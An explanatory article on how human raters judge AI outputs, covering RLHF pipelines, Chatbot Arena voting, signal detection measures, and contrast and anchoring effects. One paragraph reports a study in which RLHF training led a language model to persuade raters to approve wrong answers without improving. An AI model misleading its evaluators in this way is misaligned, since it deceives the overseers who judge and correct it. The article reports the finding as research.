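# How Exposure to Alternatives Changes Human Judgments of AI Outputs

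## How people's verdicts on AI outputs are collected and used

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a summary or a picture. Developers need these judgments because many requests have no single correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum, but a reader has to judge whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

The verdicts are used mainly by AI companies to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and by public leaderboards to rank models. In both cases, a rater may judge the same output good or bad depending on whether they compare it with a second answer on the screen, an answer they remember from a minute ago, or the output of a better model they use at home.

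### Ways of asking

An absolute judgment is a verdict on one output by itself. A comparative judgment is a choice or ranking among outputs that the rater sees together. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, similarly distinguishes selecting the best model from characterizing how good that model is. It found that evaluation techniques at the time concentrated on selecting the best model.

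| Format | What the rater does | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Gives one answer a number, for example from 1 to 5 | Absolute |
| Yes/no label | Marks whether one answer has a given fault, such as an invented fact | Absolute |
| Thumbs up or down | Marks one answer as good or bad | Absolute |
| Choice between two | Picks the better answer, sometimes with a tie option or a degree of preference | Comparative |
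| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | Comparative |
| "Both are bad" | Rejects both answers of a pair | Absolute, within a comparison |

Rating a single answer on an absolute scale can still involve comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes a five-point scale on which 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful. A rater needs some idea of what other answers are like to decide what is special or notable.

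Forms for comparing two answers vary in how many options they give the rater. A five-point form offers A much better, A better, a tie, B better and B much better. Some early RLHF work used eight points, and an even number leaves no middle option for a tie. Each rating records how the two answers compare rather than scoring either one separately. According to Lambert, developers often reduce these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. Developers also turn absolute scores into comparisons. One method pairs the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one, which doesn't require any rater to have seen the two side by side.

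The "both are bad" vote is a hybrid. Its best-known home is Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the vote with a threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. Call the threshold r, and call the quality of the two answers, as the voter perceives it, q_A and q_B. The voter rejects both when

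max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose a voter puts A at 5 and B at 4 on some private scale. With a threshold of 3 the voter picks A. With a threshold of 6 the voter presses "both are bad", while still thinking A the better of the two. Other comparison forms have copied the idea or arrived at it independently. NVIDIA has annotators compare two models' answers to questions about driving videos, and its form offers five grades of preference, a mark for "both bad" and a way to skip the match.

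### Training a model on verdicts

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect people's verdicts on its answers, train a second model to predict those verdicts, and then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will favor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classic early case, InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

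OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who were each shown a prompt with four to nine answers and asked to rank them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yielded 6 comparisons and nine yielded 36. Contractors also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and filled in a set of yes/no labels, but the rankings were used for training. Two contractors agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such an open-ended task. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a rater's preference even when every answer shown is wrong.

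The second step is the reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number for each answer: a prediction of how well people would like it. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a strength s and turns the gap between two strengths into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

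If A has a strength of 2 and B a strength of 1, the gap is 1 and A should win 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal strengths give 50%. During fitting, developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each pair carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 when P is 73% and 1.31 when P is 27%.

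This formula depends only on the gap between the two strengths, so if 10 is added to both, A still wins 73% of the time. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no threshold for "good enough". Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero themselves, by shifting all scores so that the example answers their contractors had written averaged 0. The formula also relies on the assumption, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever other options are available.

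In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much the algorithm can exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, so the reward model could spread any quirk in the contractors' judgments to answers they never saw.

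Developers can then repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers. Lambert reports that RLHF works best when the answers come from models closely related to the one being trained. Raters on such a project mostly compare answers from one family of models, a narrower range than the public sees. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, and they use AI judges to supply some of the preference data that once had to come from people. The leading companies do not disclose what share comes from AI.

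### Ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 under the research organisation LMSYS, later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Volunteers compare pairs of answers because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, a large and changing crowd can't be held to the same scoring rubric, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

In what the site calls a battle, a visitor types a question, such as how to stop a dripping tap, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for one of the two. The battles that researchers have studied most also offered "tie" and "both are bad". After the vote, Arena reveals the names and draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous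 count towards the official ranking.

Voters often choose "tie" or "both are bad". In 1.8 million battles between May 2023 and August 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad", so fewer than two in three battles had a winner. A tie is weaker evidence that two models are equally good than it seems, because models of different ability can both answer an easy question well. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the difficulty of the questions in 3,000 battles and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often they drew.

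Arena ranks models by fitting one Bradley–Terry strength per model to the whole record of battles. It first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS explained in a December 2023 blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, that it switched because most of its models do not change, so the order of the games should not matter. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The published scores still use the chess scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. A gap of 1 in the formula above equals about 174 points on this scale.

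The gaps near the top of a leaderboard are usually much smaller. LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with an example computed from votes released in July 2025, in which the first model scored 1124 and the tenth 1061. By the formula, the first model would beat the tenth in only about 59% of decisive battles. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and prints a range of possible ranks beside each position to show the uncertainty.

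Feedback used to rank models can also be used to train them. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers, who use it to improve their models.

### What a rater compares an answer with

A standard RLHF pipeline assumes that a verdict measures a preference the rater already has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position*. Drawing on sixty years of behavioural research, they argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out in the situation. They accept that the usual assumption is reasonable when one answer is plainly better, and see the problem mainly in ambiguous or value-laden cases. If they are right, a verdict depends partly on what the rater is seeing or thinking about at the time.

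A rater's reference set is everything the rater compares an output with. It has four layers, from nearest to most distant: what the screen shows next to the output, what the rater saw just before, what the rater has learned over months of using AI, and what the rater imagines an answer could have been.

One middling answer to the question about the dripping tap is to unscrew the handle and replace the rubber washer. This is correct for many taps, but it omits the step of turning the water off first. The answer might earn a 3 on Lambert's scale.

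A rater's verdict on an answer depends partly on the other answer on the screen. A middling answer loses to one that starts with shutting the valve, and the rater may notice that it omits this step only because the other answer includes it. The same middling answer easily beats one that recommends turning the handle harder.

When a rater sees an answer alone, as the twentieth item of a shift, the answers just before it can affect its score. The same answer may look thin and get a 2 after a run of excellent answers, or seem refreshingly direct and get a 4 after a run of rambling ones.

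A rater who has used a stronger assistant for six months may no longer accept answers that once seemed good enough. On Arena, where voters do not choose the models, that rater might vote "both are bad" instead of picking the better answer. Chen and colleagues draw here on the psychologist Harry Helson's idea of an adaptation level, a reference point that pools a person's past experience and rises as that experience improves. They distinguish this gradual change from the momentary effect of seeing one strong answer.

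LMSYS faced this possibility in 2023, when the March version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. The March version was no longer on the site when most of the newer votes came in. Users may have preferred it, but they may also have changed how they voted or what they asked, or its rating may have benefited because it was never compared with the newer models. LMSYS put the March version back online, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. That counts against the idea that earlier voters or their questions had inflated its rating, though only a few months separated the two rounds of voting.

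Raters may compare an output with what they imagine or expect. A plumber rating an answer about a tap may find it worse than an imagined reply that first asks what kind of tap it is, since some have no washer. A rater who expected a chatbot to know nothing about plumbing could be pleasantly surprised by the same answer. Some rating forms explicitly ask for this kind of comparison. In one of OpenAI's tests for InstructGPT, contractors judged whether an output was more toxic than they would have expected from the input. For borderline cases in another test, the instructions told them to think about which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

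The tap answer stays the same, but the verdicts on it change for different reasons. The rater who saw the better answer on the screen learned about a real fault and might now catch the same omission in other answers. That would improve the rater's discrimination, the ability to tell a better output from a worse one. The tired rater on the twentieth item learned nothing new about taps, and only that rater's calibration changed, meaning where their scores sit on the scale.

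Exposure to alternatives may make people better judges of AI outputs, or it may only change the standard they apply. It is often hard to tell which has happened, because both can produce the same lower score. If exposure sharpens judgment, developers have a reason to show raters strong alternatives on purpose. If it only changes the standard, raters who have seen few alternatives and raters who have seen many give a 3 to answers of different quality, and a developer who pools their scores is mixing scales.

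## Three ways exposure can change a verdict

A rater might give the middling answer about the dripping tap a 3 one month and a 2 the next. Exposure to other answers could cause this drop in three ways. It could raise the rater's threshold for a 3, or teach the rater to notice the missing step. It could also leave the rater seeing the same strengths and faults as before but caring more about accuracy than about a friendly tone.

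### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from noisy evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels heavier on some lifts than on others. Someone who compares 18 grams with 20 grams will occasionally judge the 18-gram weight to be heavier, because it felt heavier on that lift. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the idea to preferences, which have no physical scale. The share of people who choose one brand over another indicates how far apart the two brands are on a mental scale.

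The same reasoning applies to a rater reading AI outputs. Each answer leaves an impression of quality, which varies around an average because the rater's attention and mood vary. The rater accepts the answer if the impression is above the threshold. Sensitivity, or d' ("d prime"), is the distance between two answers' average impressions, measured in standard deviations. A rater with a d' of 0 cannot tell the two answers apart.

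Suppose a rater's impressions of each answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker answer averages 0 and the better one averages 1, so d' is 1. With a threshold of 0, the rater accepts the weaker answer 50% of the time and the better one 84% of the time. If the threshold rises to 0.5, these figures fall to 31% and 69%, so both answers seem worse.

A rater who only has to pick the better answer needs no threshold. The better answer wins whenever it makes the stronger impression, which happens with probability

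P(better answer wins) = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because both impressions vary, which makes the difference between them more variable than either one. With a d' of 1 the better answer wins 76% of the time, whether the threshold is 0 or 0.5. If exposure instead improves the rater's discrimination and d' rises to 1.5, the better answer wins about 86% of the time.

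Researchers can't observe impressions, but they can estimate d' from verdicts on single answers. They need the share of good answers that the rater accepts, H, and the share of bad answers that the rater accepts, F. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The second measure, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative value means the rater is lenient. In the example, c rises from −0.5 to 0 while d' stays at 1. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses both measures for a related task, in which interrogators try to tell an AI's answers from a person's.

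Counting correct verdicts mixes the two measures. If the rater should accept the better answer and reject the weaker one, 67% of verdicts are correct at the lower threshold and 69% at the higher one. A study of exposure could report this as a small gain in accuracy, even though the rater is no better at telling the two answers apart. Wixted gives an example with a larger gap, in which two people score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Both have a d' of 2, but the second says "yes" more readily.

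Harshness can vary separately from ordering in real ratings too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges that marked essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet all the judges' scores had similar correlations with the human totals, between 0.47 and 0.56. Harshness also varied with essay quality, so a fixed correction for each judge would not fully remove it.

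Researchers in educational testing separately estimate each examiner's severity and discrimination, which is the ability to tell good work from bad. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that a model that allows only for severity assumes every examiner is competent. Developers who subtract each rater's average score before pooling ratings make a similar assumption, because the subtraction corrects for severity but not for poor discrimination.

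A score from 1 to 5 involves four thresholds, one between each pair of neighboring scores. If all four rise, scores fall, and the ranking of two models by average score can change even if the rater's view of every answer stays the same. Suppose every answer from model X has a perceived quality of 2.9, while half of model Y's answers are at 2.1 and half at 3.1. A rater who rounds up gives X an average of 3 and Y an average of 3.5, although X is better on average. If each threshold rises by 0.2, X still averages 3 but Y drops to 2.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that such rounding can reverse a rater's true preference between two systems. This reversal can happen only when the systems are within a point of each other, which is common when developers compare a new model with a slightly older one.

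### A change in weights

Suppose the rater compares two answers about the tap. The first includes shutting the valve but is clumsily written, and the rater gives it 9 for accuracy and 4 for style. The second reads well but leaves out the valve, and the rater gives it 6 for accuracy and 8 for style. If accuracy counts for 70% of the verdict and style for 30%, the first answer wins by 7.5 to 6.6. If accuracy counts for only 40%, the second wins by 7.2 to 6.0. The order flips when the weight on accuracy drops below about 57%. The rater notices the same things in both cases and applies no threshold.

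People who see the same differences between two answers can disagree about which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, but three preferred A overall and four preferred B. One person could likewise change their preference if exposure changed what they care about, which can happen when they see answers side by side instead of one at a time.

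Raters may give style more weight than the developer intended. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluency and naturalness strongly influenced human evaluators, more than factual accuracy did. AI judges have shown a similar tendency. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked them for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style results correlated perfectly with the overall results.

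A change in weights can also look like a change in discrimination. If a developer defines the better answer mainly by accuracy, a rater who starts to care more about style will pick the "wrong" answer more often, and their measured d' will fall. The same rater's d' would rise if the developer cared most about readability. So d' measures discrimination only relative to a chosen standard of quality.

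### What a "both are bad" vote can't show

A voter answers "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below the voter's threshold. Chen and colleagues list three reasons such votes could become more common even if the two models stay the same. The threshold could rise, the voter could read more closely and notice more faults, or something outside the voter could change, such as the difficulty of the questions. They call a voter "pickier" in the first two cases.

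The earlier example shows why the vote can't distinguish those two cases. With a threshold of 0, the weaker answer falls short 50% of the time and the better one 16% of the time. If the two impressions vary independently, both fall short in 8% of battles. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increases this share to 21%. The share also rises to 21% if the threshold stays at 0 but the voter reads more closely and finds enough small faults to lower both averages by 0.5.

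| What changes | Accepts weaker answer | Accepts better answer | Votes "both are bad" | Picks better answer if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 84% | 8% | 76% |
| Threshold rises by 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 21% | 76% |
| Closer reading lowers both answers by 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 21% | 76% |
| Closer reading lowers only the weaker answer by 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 11% | 86% |

A higher threshold gives the same results in every column as a closer reading of both answers, because the verdicts depend only on how far each impression lies above or below the threshold. More votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

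Studies of perception face the same problem. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people sorting lines of 5 and 7 centimetres into short and long. The lines had the tails of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make a line look longer when they point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. In the simulation, the tails changed how long the lines looked by 13% in either direction, while the threshold for calling a line long stayed at 6 centimetres. The illusion still changed c and left d' unchanged. A rise in c therefore doesn't prove that raters have merely become stricter, since they may be seeing more faults in everything.

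If raters read more closely and found more faults mainly in weaker answers, d' would rise and the better answer would win more often. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes became more common in 2024 while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. This is evidence against a large rise in d', but it is consistent with both a higher threshold and closer reading of all answers.

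The share of decisive votes is also a slightly imperfect measure, because raising the threshold changes which battles have a winner. In the example, a higher threshold raises the better answer's share from 77% to 79%. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters for a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable. The forced choice would avoid this problem, but neither question would show why an answer became unacceptable.

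### Testing for each change

To find out whether exposure improves discrimination, researchers can test raters on pairs in which one answer is known to be better, for example because a program has checked both. If raters pick the better answer more often after exposure, they have improved by that standard. Researchers can also use scores on single answers, calculating how often a good answer gets a higher score than a bad one, a figure known as the AUC. They can convert the AUC to d' with the formula d' = √2 · z(AUC), as *Represented but misread* (2026) did when testing how well language models recognize AI-written text. The result does not depend on where the threshold is set.

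Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known flaws to distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading. Researchers could take a sound answer, make a copy with one planted error, and show different raters one or the other. Raters with a higher threshold would accept both versions less often, while raters who read more closely would mainly reject the flawed copy. Asking raters to mark any error they find would also help identify a change in weights, because someone who had already noticed the error but now minds it more would mark it both before and after exposure.

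In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test with planted errors, though not to study exposure. Twelve people with teaching experience checked an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had altered 34 of the scores by at least two points, and they analysed the 26 that remained after they screened out invalid ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. By the formulas above, d' was about 1.1 and c about 0.7, so the experts leaned towards accepting the AI's scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score had been altered, so a researcher who looked only at revisions would have missed much of what they noticed.

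Agreement between raters is easier to measure because it doesn't require a known correct answer. It helps detect differences in how raters weight qualities. If raters agree on which answer is warmer and which is more direct but disagree on which is better, as in the *JudgeProfile* case, they probably weight warmth and directness differently. Agreement should also rise when raters discriminate better, because they make fewer random errors.

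But agreement can rise for other reasons. Suppose two raters judge the example answers independently with the same threshold. At a threshold of 0 they give the same verdict 62% of the time. At a threshold of 2 they reject nearly everything and agree 84% of the time, although their d' is still 1. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe measures that correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

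(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the corrected figure falls from 0.13 to 0.06.

Even corrected agreement does not show that raters are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. In one video that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator puts the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video without AI help, but the AI flagged the mistake.

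After the experts read the AI's comments, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They had all read the same comments, so they might have agreed more even if the comments had been misleading. Their average error on the AI's unaltered scores also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, which is better evidence of improvement. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, and no comparison group rated the videos twice without AI help.

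Training can exploit a bias that raters share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task, while the model got no better at either. Raters fooled by the same persuasive answer agree with one another, so Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had the correct answers.

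Developers often combine several checks. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested its annotators with attention checks, measured their agreement, and compared their labels on 210 answers with those of a more expert team. The annotators matched the experts 91% of the time on average. But both teams were trained on the same guidelines, so these checks could miss a bias in the guidelines.

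## Contrast and anchoring from what was just seen

The rater who would otherwise give the middling tap answer a 3 might give it a 2 straight after an excellent answer. This is a contrast effect, in which a judgment moves away from the item just seen. A judgment can also move towards that item, an effect psychologists call assimilation. If the tap answer has the same layout and confident tone as the excellent one, the rater may assume it is about as good and give it a 4.

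Anchoring also pulls a judgment towards something a person saw earlier, but it does not depend on comparing two items. The rater starts from a value, such as a 4 that a colleague already entered on the form, and adjusts it too little. An anchor can even be a number unrelated to the answer.

### Why judgments move in different directions

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun it in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

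People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted that result upwards too little.

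*Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, 2006) is a classic study of assimilation and contrast. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts scored higher when the previous gymnast had performed well, which is assimilation. Laboratory experiments in the same paper varied how similar two athletes seemed, for example by giving them the same nationality or different ones. Their scores moved closer together when the athletes seemed alike and further apart, showing contrast, when they seemed different. The usual explanation is that judges who first notice similarities look for more similarities, while those who first notice differences look for more differences.

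*Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004) found a similar pattern in exam marking. Participants played a teacher and graded two students in turn, the first of whom was either good or bad. Before grading, they did a seemingly unrelated task that led them to focus on either similarities or differences. Assimilation was more likely after a focus on similarities, and contrast after a focus on differences. Across three experiments, assimilation was the stronger effect. If this carries over to AI outputs, raters may show more assimilation between two answers from the same model family than between two that plainly differ.

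In further experiments, Haar let participants choose the exam questions. They asked harder questions when they expected a good student, especially early in the exam. People who test chatbots with their own questions could do the same, so a good first impression could change both what they ask and how they judge the answers.

Competition records are harder to interpret than experiments, because the performances differ as well as the order. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) analysed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 finals. Within single rounds, the correlation between each judge's consecutive scores was negative in six of the eight events, between −0.19 and −0.36, and about zero in the other two. Over whole events, the correlation was positive, between 0.04 and 0.29. This looks like assimilation, but high scores cluster early and low scores late because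 divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them.

Even the negative correlations are weaker evidence of contrast than they seem. A round has only eight dives, and any score that follows the highest one must be lower or equal. Consecutive scores in a random order would therefore have an average correlation of about −0.14 without any bias. The diving order also stayed the same in every round, so if a strong pair happened to follow a weak one, it did so each time. A developer looking for contrast in a log of consecutive ratings faces the same problems, especially if easy prompts come first in the queue.

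Experiments avoid these problems by keeping the target the same. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment in which college students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Raters in such experiments were usually untrained and marked only a few essays. Large-scale exam marking has produced different results, including assimilation.

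Psychologists also disagree about what the earlier item changes. Bless and Schwarz (2010) describe two groups of theories. In one, which includes Helson's adaptation-level theory, the earlier item changes the standard a person judges by, and contrast is the more robust outcome. In the other, it changes how the person sees the item being judged. As with "both are bad" votes, a lower score alone can't show which of the two changed.

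In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator said in an interview that a run of subjective texts might have led them to look for signs of objectivity in the next one, and so to rate it as more objective. This fits a contrast effect that changes how people see the target by shifting their attention, but it is only one person's impression.

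### The same agent after a weak or a strong one

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an early direct test of contrast in ratings of AI, reported in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*. They recruited 900 crowd workers, 150 for each of six experiments, to rate videos of AI agents playing Atari games. Weak agents reached 10% of a state-of-the-art agent's score, moderate agents 40–60%, and strong agents 100%.

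Each participant watched one complete game by a weak, moderate or strong agent, rated it, and then watched and rated a moderate agent. The scale ran from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), with no further guidelines. The researchers hid the game score because people who train an agent often have no objective measure. They excluded participants who failed questions about the task and the game, which left 31 to 41 people in each group.

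In all three games, people rated the moderate agent higher than the control group did if they had seen a weak agent first, and lower if they had seen a strong one first. All six differences were statistically significant. The last two columns give rough estimates of their size, based on the published test statistics. They compare a random person from each of these groups with a random person from the control group, and show how often one would give a higher rating than the other, counting a tie as half. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%.

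| Game | Rating of weak agent | Rating of moderate agent | Rating of strong agent | Weak-first rater above control | Strong-first rater below control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.94 | 2.63 | 4.50 | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 2.12 | 3.03 | 3.68 | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 1.16 | 4.06 | 4.50 | 69% | 64% |

The comparison with the control group has a flaw. The control group watched two moderate agents, and Ramesh and colleagues used its rating of the first as the "ground truth". The other groups rated the moderate agent second, so the groups differed in the position of the rated video as well as in the other agent they saw. People may rate a second video differently regardless of what the first showed, for instance because they understand the game better by then. That would shift both groups' ratings in the same direction, so it can't explain why one group gave higher ratings and the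 other lower, but it could make one effect look too large and the other too small.

Comparing the weak-first group with the strong-first group avoids this flaw, because both rated the moderate agent second. Ramesh and colleagues reported that comparison directly only for a version of Pong that showed participants the game score. Even with the score visible, the weak-first group again gave higher ratings. A randomly chosen member of that group gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the strong-first group about 78% of the time. In comparisons with the control group, the weak agent had a clear effect (73%), but the strong agent's effect was small and not statistically significant (55%, p = 0.07).

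The first Pong experiment used a target agent recorded 40% of the way through its training. Ramesh and colleagues repeated it with agents at 60% and 80%, and found a contrast effect at 60% but no significant difference between the groups at 80% (p = 0.24). They suggest that viewers could hardly tell the 80% agent from the strong one. This could explain why seeing the strong agent no longer lowered the ratings, but seeing the weak one should still have raised them. Perhaps the 80% agent played so well that its ratings had little room to rise.

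These experiments show that the reference set can change a score while the target stays the same. They don't show whether people became better or worse at telling agents apart, because nobody rated two different target agents. The "ground truth" rating is also not necessarily the most accurate. Someone who has just watched expert Pong may have learned what good play looks like, so their lower rating may be better informed.

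The agents also differed more from each other than many pairs of chatbot answers do, and Chen and colleagues found no momentary contrast on Chatbot Arena.

### Training on feedback that shifts

Ramesh and colleagues then examined what contrast might do to an agent in training. No person gave any feedback in this part. The researchers simulated a trainer who becomes stricter as the agent improves, by scaling the game's own reward:

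simulated reward = L × game reward

The factor L starts at 1 and falls, either linearly or exponentially, as the agent's highest score so far rises. The simulated trainer updates L at every new high score, every 2 million steps, or only once, halfway through the 10 million steps of training. The table gives the average game score over the last million steps.

| How the reward fell | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
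|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (unchanged reward) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

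In Breakout, the score dropped from 24.2 to 0.3 or 0.4 whenever the reward fell exponentially. In Pong, where −21 means losing every point, an agent whose reward fell linearly at every new high score ended at −20.3. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that frequent and large changes in feedback are the most harmful.

Shifting feedback can ruin training, but it did not always do harm in these experiments. Seven of the 24 skewed conditions beat the unchanged reward. A single linear reduction improved the result in all four games, and in Beam Rider a linear reduction every 2 million steps more than doubled the score. When the reward was reduced at every new high score, the linear reduction did more damage than the exponential one in Pong and Space Invaders.

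The simulated trainer also differs from the people in the experiments. L depends on the highest score the agent has reached, so the trainer never becomes more lenient after a run of bad games, as someone affected by contrast with the last game would. An exponential fall can also shrink the reward to almost nothing, whereas participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The collapse in Breakout is therefore not an estimate of how much damage human contrast effects would do.

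Other researchers had already noticed that people change their feedback as an agent learns. Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Isbell and Shelton, whose users gave exponentially fewer rewards as an agent improved. Contrast could explain this, but so could sensible teaching. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues argued in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that trainers praise or criticise an action depending on the learner's current policy, meaning how it currently tends to behave. They treat feedback as a measure of advantage:

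advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's current actions

Suppose a trainer is coaching a plumbing assistant, and one of its answers, about a tap, is worth 6 points. While the assistant's typical answer is worth 4, the tap answer has an advantage of +2 and the trainer praises it. Once the typical answer is worth 7, the advantage is −1 and the trainer criticises it. The two verdicts contradict each other if the learning algorithm treats them as fixed scores for the answer, but both are correct if it treats them as advantage, because the answer was better than the typical one at first and worse later.

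So whether a shift in feedback is an error depends partly on how the algorithm interprets it. But participants in the Atari experiments can't have been using their ratings to teach the agents, because they were watching recordings and couldn't influence how the agents played.

### Scores over a long session

Someone who scores the first of 50 answers doesn't yet know how good the other 49 are. Raters may therefore avoid extreme scores at the start, which puts a very good early answer at a disadvantage. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites figure skating research in which performing one place later raised a skater's final percentile by about 2% on average.

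Wang and Pananjady propose a model in which a score depends on the item's position t in the sequence and on its rank r among the items so far, counted from the worst:

score = x(t, r) + random noise

At any one position, higher-ranked items get higher scores on average, but items with the same rank can get different scores at different positions.

Suppose a rater scores each answer by predicting its final rank in the whole batch, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the answers arrive in random order, the guess with the smallest average squared error is about r / (t + 1), where t is the number of answers seen so far and r is the current answer's rank among them, counting up from the worst. The first answer gets 0.5 however good it is, because the rater has nothing to compare it with.

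| Position | True quality | Rank so far, from the worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Worst | 1 of 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Third best | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Second best | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

The fourth answer gets the highest score even though the rater knows that the first was better. The scores still determine the true order. Multiplying the fourth answer's score by 5 gives 3, its rank from the bottom among the four answers, so exactly one earlier answer must be better. Inserting each answer in turn at its rank puts the first answer on top, followed by the fourth, the third and the second.

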